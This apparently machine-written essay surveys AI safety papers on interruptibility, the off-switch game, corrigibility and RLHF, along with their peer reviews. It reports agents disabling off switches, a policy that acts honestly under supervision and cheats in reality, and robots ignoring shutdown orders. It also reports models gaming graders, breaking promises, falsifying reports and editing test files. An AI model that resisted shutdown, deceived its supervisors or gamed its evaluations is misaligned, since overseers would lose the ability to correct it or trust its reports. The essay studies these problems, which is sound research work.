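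Six reviewers assessed Steinhardt and Liang's paper on estimating error without labels, and two of them said they might not have understood significant parts. Most of the criticism was about the assumption of three independent views, which Steinhardt and Liang had called surprisingly weak. One reviewer found it rather strong. Another compared it to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that assumes features are independent, an assumption "which almost never holds". That reviewer called the paper borderline, wanted to know how badly the estimates would fail without the assumption, and asked for tests on more than one dataset. A third doubted that the paper went far enough beyond a method from 2010, but withdrew the objection after reading the other reviews.

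Four of the six reviewers use "risk" in the statistical sense, meaning a model's average loss. None of the reviewers connects the method with AI safety.

### Reviews of the 2017 papers

The paper on human preferences by Christiano and colleagues divided its reviewers. The first wanted NIPS to accept it, called the problem important and predicted that it would "get a lot of attention from the community", despite "little theory and no guarantees". This reviewer also suspected that people judge clips by where they seem to be leading, not only by the reward earned in them, which would help explain why human answers sometimes worked better than the true reward.

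The second review is three sentences long and dismissed the method as "a trivially extension" of earlier ones. The third reviewer found the contribution incremental and hesitated to accept a paper whose main advance was to put neural networks into an existing method. This reviewer was also troubled that agents trained on synthetic answers had beaten agents trained on the true reward, because the answers came from that reward and should have contained less information. The authors' explanation that the learned rewards were smoother did not satisfy the reviewer. The three reviewers disagreed about how new the method for training agents was, and none of them mentioned safety or misalignment.

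All three reviewers of the paper on repeated IRL by Amin and colleagues liked the theory. One asked whether a wrong action in a rarely visited state should count as a surprise, since it might barely lower the policy's overall value. The same reviewer came closest to discussing the long-term argument, writing that the examples in the introduction were good motivation but too broad to show how the algorithms might work in practice, and "a little too 'strong AI' to be helpful". "Strong AI" here means machines with general, human-like ability.

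The reviewer was asking for a more concrete example, not complaining about science fiction. The second reviewer also wanted one, and was the only one of the three to mention safety, saying that the hidden reward function might represent "norms, preferences and safety considerations". The third would have liked some experiments. In the preprint, Amin and colleagues had used an ordinary working day as their example, with coffee, a drive to work and conversations with coworkers. The person considers her health, her finances, morality and the law in all of these tasks, and a system that could look after all of that would need fairly general abilities.

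The reviewers of "Inverse Reward Design" used terms closer to the paper's own than other reviewers did. One credited Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem" and recommended acceptance, but wanted a realistic task and a reward written by a person. Another described the aim as reducing unintended consequences and called the topic highly relevant for NIPS, but could not follow the central derivation.

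The confusion was between two sums that both belong in the calculation. Bayes' rule requires a sum over all the rewards the designer might have intended, but the authors were discussing a sum over all the proxies she might have written. The reviewer suspected that the notation had caused the confusion. After the authors explained, the reviewer added an update saying that the section was now much clearer and the score had changed.

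The third reviewer found the problem relevant to the real world but the illustration of reward hacking confusing. The reviewer suggested that a better picture might show a racing agent that earns a high reward for cutting corners "or driving over people". This is a vivid example of a wrong objective doing harm, but a badly programmed car would be enough to cause that harm.

Of all the motivating examples, reviewers responded most warmly to El Mhamdi and colleagues' self-driving cars. One reviewer called the example "pretty good", and another wrote that it "clearly" illustrated the need for research in this area. The first reviewer also pointed out that cars of different makes might not exchange information about interruptions unless there were a global norm, and suggested discussing this in the conclusion, as the published version does. The same reviewer found a missing condition in one of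 the proofs in the appendix.

The remaining reviewer was less impressed, because the work covered a very limited setting and had no experiments, even artificial ones, to illustrate its practical implications. The analysis applied only to agents that store their estimates in tables, and it left out on-policy methods. The NIPS reviewer who praised the example as showing a need also said, about a year after UAI 2016, that the 2016 paper on safe interruptibility had opened many avenues of research.

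### Counting mentions of long-term risk

These six papers had 22 reviews in total, not counting those of the NIPS paper on safe exploration, whose authors were concerned with robots that damage themselves or their surroundings. No reviewer mentions long-term risk from advanced AI.

| Paper | Reviews | Mentions of long-term risk | Closest remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative IRL | 4 | 0 | A request to explain King Midas |
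| Steinhardt and Liang | 6 | 0 | – |
| Christiano and colleagues | 3 | 0 | – |
| Amin and colleagues | 3 | 0 | Examples too "strong AI" |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, inverse reward design | 3 | 0 | The "value alignment problem" |
| El Mhamdi and colleagues | 3 | 0 | The need for research on interruptions |

The reviewers' silence about long-term safety concerns is hard to interpret. The proofs did not depend on these concerns, so reviewers could ignore them whether they agreed with them or thought them absurd. Most of these authors had also written only a sentence or two about them.

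The sample also contains only papers that NIPS accepted. If a reviewer rejected another submission for discussing superintelligence, that review isn't public. The pages don't give scores either. Cooperative IRL may have been accepted narrowly, as its fourth review suggests, or the other three reviewers may have scored it higher than their comments imply.

UAI and IJCAI did not publish reviews, so none are public for "Safely Interruptible Agents" or "The Off-Switch Game". These two papers discuss highly intelligent machines resisting shutdown most directly, so their reviewers would have had the most reason to comment on it.

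## After 2017: limits found in the interruptibility and off-switch results

Much of the later criticism of the two shutdown papers came from people close to the original work, including Laurent Orseau, Tom Everitt and Stuart Russell. They mostly accepted the theorems and asked what happens when an assumption fails.

### A test on a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which had Orseau among its eight authors, turned safe interruptibility into a test that anyone could run. An agent in a warehouse has to walk down a narrow corridor to a goal. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by taking a longer route to step on a button first. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

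*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same grid, lists the direct route as 8 steps and the route via the button as 12. The direct route is therefore worth 42 points without an interruption and −100 with one, or −29 on average. The route via the button is always worth 38, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that doesn't, so they scored only the episodes without an interruption, where the direct route is 4 points better.

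*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two deep RL agents, each trained for a million steps. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button that disabled interruptions. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, left the button alone, as the 2016 theory predicted, but only after a small change to the program. The change made Rainbow learn from the move that actually happened rather than the one it chose. During an interruption, Rainbow would try to move left, and the environment would replace this with a move up that got it nowhere. Had Rainbow recorded "left", its data would have shown that moving left often fails, and it would have treated the interruption as part of how the environment works.

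Leike and colleagues called their score an imperfect approximation of the 2016 definition. It can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted, since the agent could then press the button in the episodes where it would be interrupted and walk straight to the goal in the rest. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied the grid to agents built on language models.

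### The price of ignoring interruptions

Another grid in the same set has a flask of whisky on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns the agent 5 points, but afterwards 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, drank the whisky, but it learned to walk around the flask when the researchers gave it Sarsa's update rule. Q-learning estimates the value of drinking as if the agent could still choose every move afterwards, which is also why it ignores interruptions.

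*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) puts both cases into one model. The model adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a stop button, a faulty motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

Langlois and Everitt showed that the gridworlds paper was wrong to attribute the difference between the algorithms to off-policy and on-policy learning. Sarsa can update its estimates with the action actually taken next, or with one drawn from the agent's own policy, as in the 2016 repair. Both versions are on-policy, but the second converges to the same values as Q-learning and ignores interruptions. The difference depends on the equation an algorithm is solving and whether the modified actions appear in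 it.

Their main experiment was about oversight. An agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and it can exploit a flaw in the reward in either setting. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it did not choose. The averages below follow from these rules.

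| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Sarsa with its own policy's action | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with the actual action | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always worked honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and keep what scores best, found a policy that behaves well in the simulation so that it can cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt called this a kind of "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term. They considered Q-learning's policy arguably preferable, although it earned the least, because it lets the supervisor see the flaw in the reward.

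This partly answers the question about policy search that Orseau and Armstrong had left open. Judging policies only by their total reward creates an incentive to avoid interruptions, and Langlois and Everitt offered no fix. They also reran simplified versions of the two grids. Some algorithms left the off switch alone and some avoided the whisky, but none did both.

A designer can get both right only by deciding in advance which disturbances the agent should learn about. If the agent records the moves it intended after drinking, instead of the random ones it made, Q-learning treats the drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid it.

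### Neural networks and foresight

The 2016 and 2021 proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action, and an agent that tries every pair infinitely often. A neural network changes its estimates for many states at once. Interruptions affect which states the agent visits, so they could also distort its estimates for states where nobody interrupts it. The proofs don't rule this out. Rainbow's result is encouraging, but it comes from one very small grid.

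A more basic problem is that an agent can foresee being interrupted. If it plans with an accurate model of the warehouse and its own off switch, it can calculate that the button is worth 38 and the direct route −29 before anyone has ever interrupted it. Yudkowsky, who had pointed out this gap, treated interruptibility as only one subproblem of corrigibility. He also argued that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about the code responsible for its indifference would have no reason to preserve that code.

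The idealised agent in the 2016 paper avoids this by leaving the override out of its plans. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this kind of approach "ignorance". Ignorance is easy to arrange in a simple learner, but it is much less clear how to maintain it in a system that can read about itself.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) simulates a learner that earns reward from its own activity and from caring for its supervisor, who sometimes interrupts it. If the learner can switch her off, it will do so unless the reward for care is at least about 82% of the reward for its own activity. It frequently switched her off in all five runs of the versions labelled "STOP", but almost never did in the versions based on correction.

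### Conditions for human control

In 2023 UAI published a broader treatment of the problem. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, asked what an agent would have to do for a person to remain in control of it. Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that a user never asks to stop, or open a new window when she closes the old one. They call an agent **shutdown instructable** if it meets three conditions:

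1. Obedience: it shuts down whenever the person asks.
2. Vigilance: it makes sure that she asks whenever, given what she knows, she should expect to be better off if it stopped.
3. Caution: shutting it down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of utility.

The caution condition is needed because an agent could meet the other two by making itself indispensable. For example, a hospital that can't run without its software won't switch it off. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent meeting all three conditions benefits the person on average.

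They then checked the existing proposals against this definition. Utility indifference removes the agent's incentive to influence the person's instruction, but the agent may still build other agents that ignore the button. Causal indifference, a variant by Jessica Taylor, makes the agent prepare for either instruction while disregarding its own influence on which one it gets. This gives it a reason not to build such agents. Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the person well informed.

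Cooperative IRL aims instead at what Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment, meaning that the agent stops whenever it should, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Suppose the chatbot manipulates its user into giving the opposite of the instruction she would otherwise have given, and then does the opposite of what she says. It stops exactly when she would have wanted, so it is shutdown aligned. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, she could not get it to obey her. An agent that is obedient and ensures that its user is vigilant does not have this problem. Carey and Everitt proved that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, after any change of mind that leaves her vigilant, she does at least as well as she would if the agent shut down immediately.

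Carey and Everitt also proposed an algorithm that maximises reward subject to the three conditions. It satisfies the definition by construction, but two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, depend on the person's true utility function. As they acknowledged, a designer who had that function could build a machine to maximise it instead.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still described corrigibility as an open problem. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

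### Other kinds of human error in the off-switch game

The main theorem about human error in the off-switch game assumed a bell-shaped belief and a particular formula for mistakes. Tobias Wängberg and his co-authors dropped both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*. They modelled the person who errs as a rational one whose preferences are sometimes reversed, so that she maximises her utility with some probability and minimises it otherwise. Because she has only two choices, this produces the same behaviour as making mistakes, and standard game theory applies.

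The robot's best move turns out to depend on just five numbers. These are the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each of the two cases. Take the earlier action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and a careless supervisor who approves 98% of good actions but stops only 10% of bad ones. Waiting is worth

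0.6 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.28

and acting is worth 2, so the robot should still ask her. She catches few bad actions, but she blocks even fewer good ones. (The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its last term. The proof has the right one, used here.)

### A wrong prior

All of these calculations assume that the robot's beliefs are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considered a robot whose programmers may have made a mistake. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50.

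In one case in ten, the program contains a sign error, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the action whatever she orders. In half of those cases, 5% of the total, θ is 1 and she loses 50 points, which lowers her average by 2.5. She can earn at most 2 in each of the other cases, which raises her average by at most 1.9, so it is negative however she behaves. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates a higher value for continuing than for stopping.

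Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. Suppose the formula is correct, but the designers gave θ = 1 a probability of 1 in 10,000 when it should have been a half. The human orders a shutdown, and the robot believes that she gives the wrong order one time in 200. Her order multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 199, which raises its probability to about 2%. The robot then estimates that continuing is worth 2 − 52 × 0.0195, or about 1, while stopping is worth 0. It continues because one order is not enough evidence to overcome the wrong prior, and if θ is 1 she loses 50 points.

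If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can first order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. She then gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. The problem returns if a faulty robot can find a route on which no shutdown command is available. Carey concluded that the off-switch theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted a small, separately verified shutdown module that the robot would have no incentive to remove and that would work even if the rest of the program had serious errors.

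### A robot with nothing left to learn

As the robot in the off-switch game learns more about the human, its incentive to wait for the human's decision shrinks toward zero. Safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

How serious it is that the robot stops deferring depends on what it has learned. If it has correctly worked out what the human wants, nothing is lost, because it already does what she would order. But if what she wants was never among the possibilities it considered, it will settle on the best of the wrong ones and treat her reaching for the switch as human error. Milli and colleagues had seen the same thing in their simulations with missing features. People want an off switch mainly for this second case, in which the robot's uncertainty no longer protects them.

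Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, proved a version of the objection. If the robot observes everything relevant that the human observes, or if she can tell it everything she knows, the two have an optimal pair of policies in which the robot never waits for her.

### Private information

The original game also assumed that the human knows at least as much as the robot about the proposed action. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, studied what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

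In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot doesn't, but it knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
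|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, she must decide from the version number alone. She stops the code on 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average over all four cases is 1. The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is higher than for any other pair of policies. So the best robot sometimes acts without asking a person who never makes a mistake, even though both want the same outcome.

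When the robot defers in this solution, the human can infer that the code is modern. If the robot could tell her which code it had, it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. The average would also be 2 if she could tell the robot her version number, but the robot would then never need to defer.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information or letting the robot communicate more can make the robot wait less often. Garber and colleagues give a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the human sees only the first digit, the robot always waits and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, the average payoff rises to 1.33, but the robot runs one type of code without asking. They also prove that giving the robot one more possible message can change it from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the human ignores what the robot reveals by asking,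 informing her better can lower the payoff, so the robot may have a reason to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that maximises the human's own payoff in these games is still a reason for concern, because the payoff function may not capture everything she wants. They also kept two generous assumptions, that the game lasts one round and that asking her does not reduce the payoff.

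### Listening without deferring

Neth returned to the simpler game and gave two reasons why an uncertain robot might still not defer. One is that the robot might not value information. The theorem that free information never hurts requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is NP-hard in general, so a real system would only approximate it, and a sensible agent should allow for errors in its own updating. Designers might also prefer a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and such agents sometimes avoid evidence because it could mislead them.

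The other reason holds even for a perfect reasoner. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and her answer always reflects her preference, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is instead misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%.

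The original paper had already shown that a confident robot should bypass a person who errs. Neth distinguishes listening to a person from deferring to them. At ε = 2%, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer if he can still book the hotel whatever she says, but deferring removes that option. The theorem about free information therefore supports listening to people, but not the stronger conclusion that robots will let people stop them.

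Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer if his prior is reasonable, since he would usually be overruling a misunderstanding. But a good prior is presumably as hard to specify as a reward function, so the earlier objection about priors in cooperative IRL applies here too. With higher stakes, such as a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, one case of misplaced confidence could have irreversible consequences.

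### Preferences and behaviour

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that better observation of people would not be enough to get the prior right. A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and how she turns wants into actions. Both are unknown, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

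To infer what people want from their choices, a robot needs an assumption about how the two are related, and it can't get that assumption from the choices alone. For example, someone who walks around a puddle may dislike water and plan well. She may also love water and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would please her, or she may want nothing and walk that way out of habit. These explanations always predict the same steps, so further observation can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd explanations can be about as simple as the true one.

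Evans and colleagues had found a milder form of this problem, in which allowing for more kinds of human error makes more preferences consistent with the observed behavior. In cooperative IRL and the off-switch game, the researchers themselves choose what to assume about how rational the human is.

### Defences and larger games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the off-switch game as a simplified model from the start, comparing it to the prisoner's dilemma. They expected its main lesson, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, to hold in richer settings. Hadfield-Menell has also described assistance games more as tools for analysing how people and machines interact than as designs for a machine. On this view, the file-deletion example is a use of the theory rather than evidence against it, because it shows that one of the assumptions mattered.

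The main lesson has held up in a limited form. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) modelled a robot that uses machine learning to estimate a human's utilities from her signals. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities. But uncertainty is not enough by itself, since Carey's robot with the bad prior was also uncertain and ignored the order to stop. Carey thought the two approaches could probably be combined by including the verified shutdown module he wanted in a cooperative IRL system.

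This defence is less useful for building an assistant, because solving the games still takes a lot of computation. In 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of assistance games that a robot can solve exactly after seeing a single human action. Their example also shows how quickly an ordinary IRL robot can become impossible to correct.

A person and a robot are taking turns building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one block left to place. Her block must go on the side for the first shape but can go on the side or on top for the second. An IRL robot models someone who wants the second shape as equally likely to choose either place, so a block on the side only doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot initially gave the second shape a probability above two thirds, it will still rate that shape more likely and finish it, even if she wants the first. She cannot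 prevent this with her block, however rational the robot's model takes her to be.

In the new method, the robot assumes that the person considers its reaction when she places her block. If she wanted the second shape, she would put the block on top, where it can't be misread. The robot therefore takes a block on the side to mean the first shape and builds the right one, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes a robot easier to correct even if its model of the person is inaccurate. The method works only if every goal has some action that distinguishes it from the others. Someone who wants the second shape but puts her block on the side without thinking could also end up with the first.

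## After 2017: citations and practical use

While theorists tested the assumptions of the shutdown papers, engineers used the method from "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" to train language models. By 2026 almost every chat model depended on some version of it. None of the other papers had a comparable use, and the available figures show that they were also cited less.

### Citation figures

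These figures come from secondary sites that count in different ways, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

In a *Certificate of Recognition* issued in March 2026, Paper Digest ranked the preferences paper the 15th most influential of the 679 papers accepted at NIPS 2017. The ranking combines citations in research papers and granted patents. One NIPS reviewer had dismissed the paper as a trivial extension of earlier methods.

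The 2016 preprint of "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, had 183 citations in April 2026, or about 20 a year, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. AI safety articles published between 2017 and 2022 average 45 citations, and AI articles in general average 21, according to ETO's *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University. The preprint is well above both averages, though those articles had less time to collect citations because ETO last updated its data in December 2024.

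Longterm Wiki marks only four of the 183 citations as "influential". The search engine Semantic Scholar uses the same label for citations where the cited work seems to have mattered to the citing paper, so the figures probably come from there. If the label is roughly right, most citing papers mention the off-switch game only in passing, perhaps in an introductory sentence about the risk of machines resisting shutdown. Such citations show that the paper has become a standard reference, but not that anyone has used its theorems.

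Only an upper limit is available for citations of "Safely Interruptible Agents". In September 2025, Rankless' page *Laurent Orseau*, which uses the open database OpenAlex, listed a combined 265 citations for Orseau's 17 indexed papers. Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. By this count, the interruptibility paper probably has far fewer than 265. The newspaper stories about a "big red button" evidently did not lead to a large research literature.

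Christiano and colleagues are cited more because they described a procedure, and anyone who trains a model with it has a reason to cite them. The shutdown papers offer definitions and theorems, which matter mainly to the few people who write about shutdown. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, estimated that safety made up less than 1% of AI research. ETO, which defines the field differently, puts it at 2%.

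A ranking of "safety papers" also depends on who draws up the list. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), which covers transformative AI, warns that papers on the edge of the field can dominate its citation counts, because subjects such as self-driving cars have wider audiences. One commenter said a missing paper on image recognition would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The compiler thought people would have done such work even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. He also compared citations to activity on Twitter, where the most discussed topics are not the most important ones.

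### Readers in robotics, safety theory and philosophy

Many later users of cooperative IRL were in robotics. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot is a recent example. At MIT, Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group lists a 2025 paper, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, which drops the assumption that the robot starts with a fixed list of possible goals. This change addresses the old objection that a robot can't learn a preference its prior has ruled out.

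Robotics researchers may be interested in reward learning for reasons other than long-term safety. Toner and Acharya used citation links to sort research papers into clusters, and found three with a substantial amount of work on learning rewards. These clusters held 4,039 papers, all within the larger field of human–robot interaction. Much of the work seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users, and Toner and Acharya thought the label "AI safety" was an awkward fit for reward learning.

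The most cited papers in those clusters were a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations and two early papers on IRL, from 2000 and 2004. Russell co-wrote the 2000 paper and Abbeel the 2004 paper, and both later co-wrote "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". Because they had helped to found the field whose researchers later cited it, roboticists would probably have read the new paper regardless of what its introduction said about the future of humanity.

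"The Off-Switch Game" has a more varied readership. Safety theorists have changed its assumptions one at a time, and Neth wrote about it in the philosophy journal *Philosophical Studies*. "Safely Interruptible Agents" is cited mostly by safety researchers, although El Mhamdi's group approached it from distributed computing.

### From video clips to chatbots

At first, researchers used the preferences method on much the same kind of task as in 2017. ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan* page lists the 2018 follow-up on Atari games, then papers on learning rewards for instructions (2019) and on asking people to judge hypothetical behaviour (2020). In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Leike, Legg, Armstrong and Orseau examined the danger that an agent learning a reward while acting on it could influence what it learns.

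The move to language models began in earnest in September 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare summaries instead of video clips. In March 2022, OpenAI extended the approach to requests of all kinds in the InstructGPT paper, whose authors included Christiano and Leike. The usual recipe has three stages:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on them.
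2. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. An RL algorithm trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The second stage still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the reward model gives one score to a whole answer instead of adding up scores for each moment. The first stage changed more, because a language model can already write a passable answer before people compare any answers, while Christiano's agents began by acting at random.

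The third stage also has a safeguard that the 2017 agents lacked. Let π be the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability that it gave to the same answer after the first stage. Training maximises

score − β log(π/π₀)

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely as before loses 0.69 points. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind that people have judged. Without it, the model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues had seen in Atari games.

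OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, in nearly the same way as InstructGPT. Most citations of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" probably date from after that release, because the paper had become the usual reference for how chatbots learn to behave, although its own experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. No yearly citation count is available to confirm this.

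By 2026 there were several variants. Rifaki's *RL from Human Feedback (RLHF) Reading List*, last updated in April 2026, includes two of the best known.

**Direct preference optimisation** (2023) needs no separate reward model. It treats β log(π/π₀) as the reward of an answer and puts it directly into the Bradley–Terry formula. If β = 1 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, their rewards are 0.69 and −0.69. The model then in effect predicts an 80% chance that a person will prefer the first. Training adjusts the language model itself until such predictions fit people's choices.

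Constitutional AI keeps the reward model, but for harmlessness it uses an AI system to compare answers against written principles, which reduces the need for human labels.

Developers also train models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for example by running tests on code. This resembles the practice before 2017, since somebody has to write the check by hand. It works well where answers are easy to check, but preferences remain important for everything else, including tone, helpfulness and tact.

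### Weaknesses of learned rewards

Reward models trained on preferences are now standard, but they have known faults. They can score flattery too highly, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that the training made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. The robot gripper that only seemed to grasp its object was an early case of the same problem. Reward models also poorly represent disagreement between people, and training with them makes a model's answers less varied.

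The people doing the comparing may not be honest either. The contractors of 2017 had no stake in how a computer played Pong, but people who rate answers about politics might have a stake in the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) showed that a single labeller who answers strategically can badly distort the result. Suppose three labellers want a feature to have a weight of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the system takes the average, 0.4. If the third pretends to want 1.0, the average rises to 0.53, which is closer to what she really wants, but the median stays at 0.4. The paper's remedy also uses a median, taken over the labellers' estimated preferences, and makes lying nearly useless.

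### Models that aim to please the grader

A reward can also go wrong because the model learns how its answers are scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL makes models try to satisfy their grader (whatever process scores their outputs) rather than users or developers.

Ordinary tests can't separate the two motives, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed this. Neither style is better, so a difference in the quotation marks the copies use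 shows whose wishes influence the model more.

They used this roundabout method because a model that reads about the grader's taste in its instructions may infer that it is being tested, and one model sided with users because it predicted that graders would reward that. The documents also had to set two parties against each other. In an early trial with only one party, a model built to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

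To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version, and noted that the original model had already favoured the grader.

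They then tested four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. The balance among those other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to all authority.

The most worrying test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

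| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late model's 87% is close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. That belief made the model keep its word, even though it also believed that its developers cared more about finishing the task. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

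Training that rewards cheating seems to make models adapt their behaviour more to what they believe about the grader. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. On one stylistic choice, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

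The o3 results come from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. The grader in these documents was an automatic code checker, not a reward model trained on human preferences, so the study is only indirect evidence about the 2017 method. Højmark and colleagues cite a closer case: Marks and others (2025) taught a model what reward models supposedly prefer, and it began to behave accordingly.

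Christiano's agents could exploit errors in a reward model, but they had no concept of being judged. A language model can have information about how its developers train and test it. If it behaves well because it predicts that a grader will reward good behavior, it may do well on safety tests without being safe when nobody is checking.

### Use without citation

A company can train a chatbot on people's comparisons without publishing a paper, and then no citation database records its use of the earlier research. Published work can also omit the citation. Højmark and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2017 blog post about learning from human preferences but not the NIPS paper it announced, so their study doesn't add to that paper's citation count. They also don't cite the papers on interruption, cooperative IRL or the off switch.

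Ideas also spread through sources that citation databases rarely cover. The Arbital wiki's article on Armstrong's utility indifference, for example, takes the word "interruptible" from him and Orseau.

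## What acceptance showed about the standing of AI safety research

When UAI accepted Orseau and Armstrong's paper, the Future of Humanity Institute announced it and described the conference as among the most prestigious in machine learning. In the same announcement, Armstrong said there was "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community". The acceptance may mean that this was changing and reviewers had begun to take long-term risk seriously, or it may mean only that they liked the formal problems and ignored the reasons for studying them. Researchers may also have got in by picking problems reviewers would like, in which case peer review changed what they studied.

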